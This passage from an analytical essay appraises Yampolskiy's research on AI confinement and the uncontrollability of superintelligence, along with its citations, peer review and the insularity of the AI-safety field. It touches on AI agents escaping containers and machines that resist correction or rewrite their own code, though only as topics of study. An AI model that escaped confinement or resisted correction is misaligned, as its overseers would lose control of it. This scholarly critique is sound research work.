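Later in the survey, Yampolskiy calls the general idea that machines will need people "highly speculative". He adds that even if they did, a single person might be enough, or a dead one. McCluskey's one-line summary therefore makes the survey's position sound more hopeful than it is. But Yampolskiy rejected the proposal without questioning the experiments, and "showing" is much too strong a word for them. The passage is a reason to check his other sources carefully, but the case for or against confinement does not depend on it.

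It also shows how little peer review can guarantee. If the researchers who review a paper for a journal share the author's assumptions, they may approve a claim that specialists elsewhere would reject.

Some of the survey's other sources look odd but are easier to defend. Yampolskiy cites William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* for the idea of legally restricting how intelligent an AI may become. A novel is a reasonable source for where an idea appeared, but not for whether it would work. He also quotes the AI researcher Hugo de Garis via Wikipedia, though a careful scholar would have found the original source.

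One July 2020 version of Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* opens with quotations from scholars, the quiz champion Ken Jennings and GPT-2, an early language model. Opening quotations are decoration, so this choice is a matter of taste. Yampolskiy's reliance on selected quotations to support claims of impossibility is a more serious fault.

### Citations and influence

Citation counts are weak evidence of the influence of Yampolskiy's work on superintelligence, because they cover all his research. A cover sheet from ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, accompanies his *Uncontrollability of AI* (2020) and lists 270 publications and 4,774 citations, or about 18 per publication. His publisher's biography lists behavioral biometrics, digital forensics and games among his main interests, so the total includes citations of unrelated work, such as his research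 on recognizing people by how they play poker.

The same sheet shows 3,821 reads and no citations for the preprint itself. The citation count is almost as uninformative, because it is undated and may have been taken soon after he posted the paper. He also published closely related versions under other titles, so people may have cited one of those instead.

According to a Lifeboat Foundation biography, more than 10,000 scientists have cited his research, and he coined the term "AI safety" in a 2011 paper. Citation databases normally count citing papers, not scientists, and one scientist can write dozens of papers. The 2011 paper's title includes "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", which makes it an early use, but proving that he coined the shorter term would require showing that no one had used it before.

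A citation is better evidence of influence when the citing paper's argument depends on it. Many papers cite earlier work only to show that other people have studied a subject. Schroeder de Witt's 2026 note on strategic confinement, which builds on Lampson, cites Yampolskiy in this way, and its argument would be the same without the reference. The papers on test containers depend much more on Yampolskiy's idea of confinement, but he co-wrote them, so they are weak evidence of his influence on other people.

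His surveys have been more clearly useful. Later reviewers of the field referred readers to his 2014 survey with Kaj Sotala for the earlier literature. That is real influence, but it comes from collecting other people's proposals and does not show that anyone relied on his theorems.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety. They found these papers by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and following references from 11 influential works. They then sorted them by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred photograph that an image classifier gets wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes machines that resist correction or change their own code. For each kind of risk, they used citation counts to pick two representative papers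 with concrete methods. None of these 16 papers is about confinement, oracle AI or AI-completeness.

This suggests that the subject had little influence on mainstream safety research, but the search probably understates that influence. It covered only papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. Yampolskiy's 2012 confinement paper has no such word in its title or abstract. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted before review), where much of the debate about superintelligence takes place.

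### Publishing and peer review in AI safety

Yampolskiy's confinement paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's essay on the singularity two years earlier. The journal suited a reply to a philosopher, but it was an unusual place for a paper on computer security, and its usual reviewers may not have been the best people to judge a security protocol. Other early work came out in conference volumes, in reports from small institutes, or on forums. In his 2012 survey, Yampolskiy wrote that "a few devoted enthusiasts" had done much of the work informally online, and that it was time for the subject to join mainstream science.

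Much of the field has since done so. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research activity from 2015 but judged most of the technical questions still open. Safety papers are now common at the leading machine learning conferences.

A field can publish more papers without checking its work any better. Navaie recorded whether each of ten papers met five standards. The papers covered training with human feedback, safety testing, the inner workings of models, and robustness.

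| What Navaie looked for | Share of the ten papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Results for worst cases or deliberate attacks | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Openness about methods and materials | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0% | 0% to 28% |

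The last row is the most worrying. If 28% of all such papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would have only about a 4% chance of containing none. But the test is strict, because a paper counted only if it cited an outside replication, audit or attack on its own central claim. Such checks usually come after publication, too late for the paper to cite them. Navaie also coded all the papers alone, and was proposing a new code of conduct to fix the gaps. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

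None of the ten papers was about confinement or impossibility proofs, which are verified differently. Independent readers can check a proof by working through its steps, without rerunning an experiment. Several have done this for the claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable, mostly in forum comments and replies from institutes.

Formal review gives less assurance about that claim than one might expect. The journal received the 2022 version of Yampolskiy's paper on March 9 and accepted it on March 31, which left about three weeks to check how results from more than a dozen fields apply to AI. That is very little time, although reviewers may have known the material already, since he had presented parts of it at a conference and a preprint had been public since 2020. The dates are a good reason not to treat acceptance as confirmation of the proofs, though they do not show that the review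 was careless.

Machine learning researchers have criticized the wider AI safety community for keeping to itself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who recalls that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, likens their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Language researchers complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Transformer has its own ties to that community, since its main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

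Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Others give the better reason that publishing is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research, and by then a result about the newest models may be out of date.

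Speed is a reasonable excuse for publishing a test of this month's model without slow review, but a poor one for an argument about every possible superintelligence, which should be as sound in three years as it is today. Such arguments have the most to gain from careful review by logicians, security researchers and complexity theorists.

People in the community disagree about how much formal review would help. In the discussion of the forum post *Publish or perish*, one participant warned that it is easy to believe you are making progress when outside reviewers would quickly demolish the work as duplicative or incompletely thought out. Another, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on forums, replied that experts discuss journal articles in private, while everyone can read and answer the comments on a post. Open comments probably catch errors faster, but they are less reliable at bringing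 in the right expert, because no editor looks for one and a forum's regular readers may share the author's blind spots.

Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, object to how the field presents itself. They argue that treating AI safety as mainly about human extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and lead people who doubt the extreme predictions to resist safety measures. They see most safety research as a continuation of older engineering work on aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

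This criticism is about who takes part and how they describe their work, so it doesn't affect whether a proof that no program can detect every harmful program is valid. But exclusion can affect quality indirectly, because a field that puts off engineers loses people who would notice, for instance, that layers of protection often fail together.

### The defense of exploratory work

Yampolskiy's defenders can point out that a new subject needs people to collect scattered ideas and state problems clearly before anyone can solve them. His 2012 survey collected proposals from economists, novelists, computer scientists and forum writers that few readers would otherwise have found in one place. Some of the proposals were bad, but a survey that explains the faults of bad proposals can save later researchers from reinventing them. It is less useful for this when it leaves out the explanation, as with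 the experiments on random number generators.

They can add that few academics wanted to do this work. The survey quotes a 2009 report by a panel of AI scientists, convened by the field's main professional association, which found "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Researchers who took these ideas seriously had few colleagues to consult and few suitable journals to publish in. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes the field as maturing from "pure speculation" into a rigorous academic subject. On that view, it is unfair to judge the early papers by the standards of an established field.

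Speculation also has to come before experiment when the subject does not yet exist. In 2012 nobody could measure how often AI agents escape from containers or how well they persuade people, and now researchers can do both. The early writers deserve credit for asking the questions, but it is harder to show that they caused the later research, because sandboxes came from ordinary computer security and the study of persuasion is much older than AI.

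This defense works best for surveys, definitions and proposals, which can be useful even when incomplete. It does not excuse errors in a proof, because presenting a proof means claiming the matter is settled, whereas proposing a rough protocol for safe questions invites others to improve it. The faults in the AI-completeness proof and the gap between imperfect control and no control are therefore more serious than any fault McCluskey found in the book's style.

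The defense also weakens with time. In 2012 Yampolskiy could fairly say that the subject had hardly entered universities. By 2020, when he argued that nobody can control a superintelligence, research had been growing for five years, and many more people could have checked the mathematics before he published.
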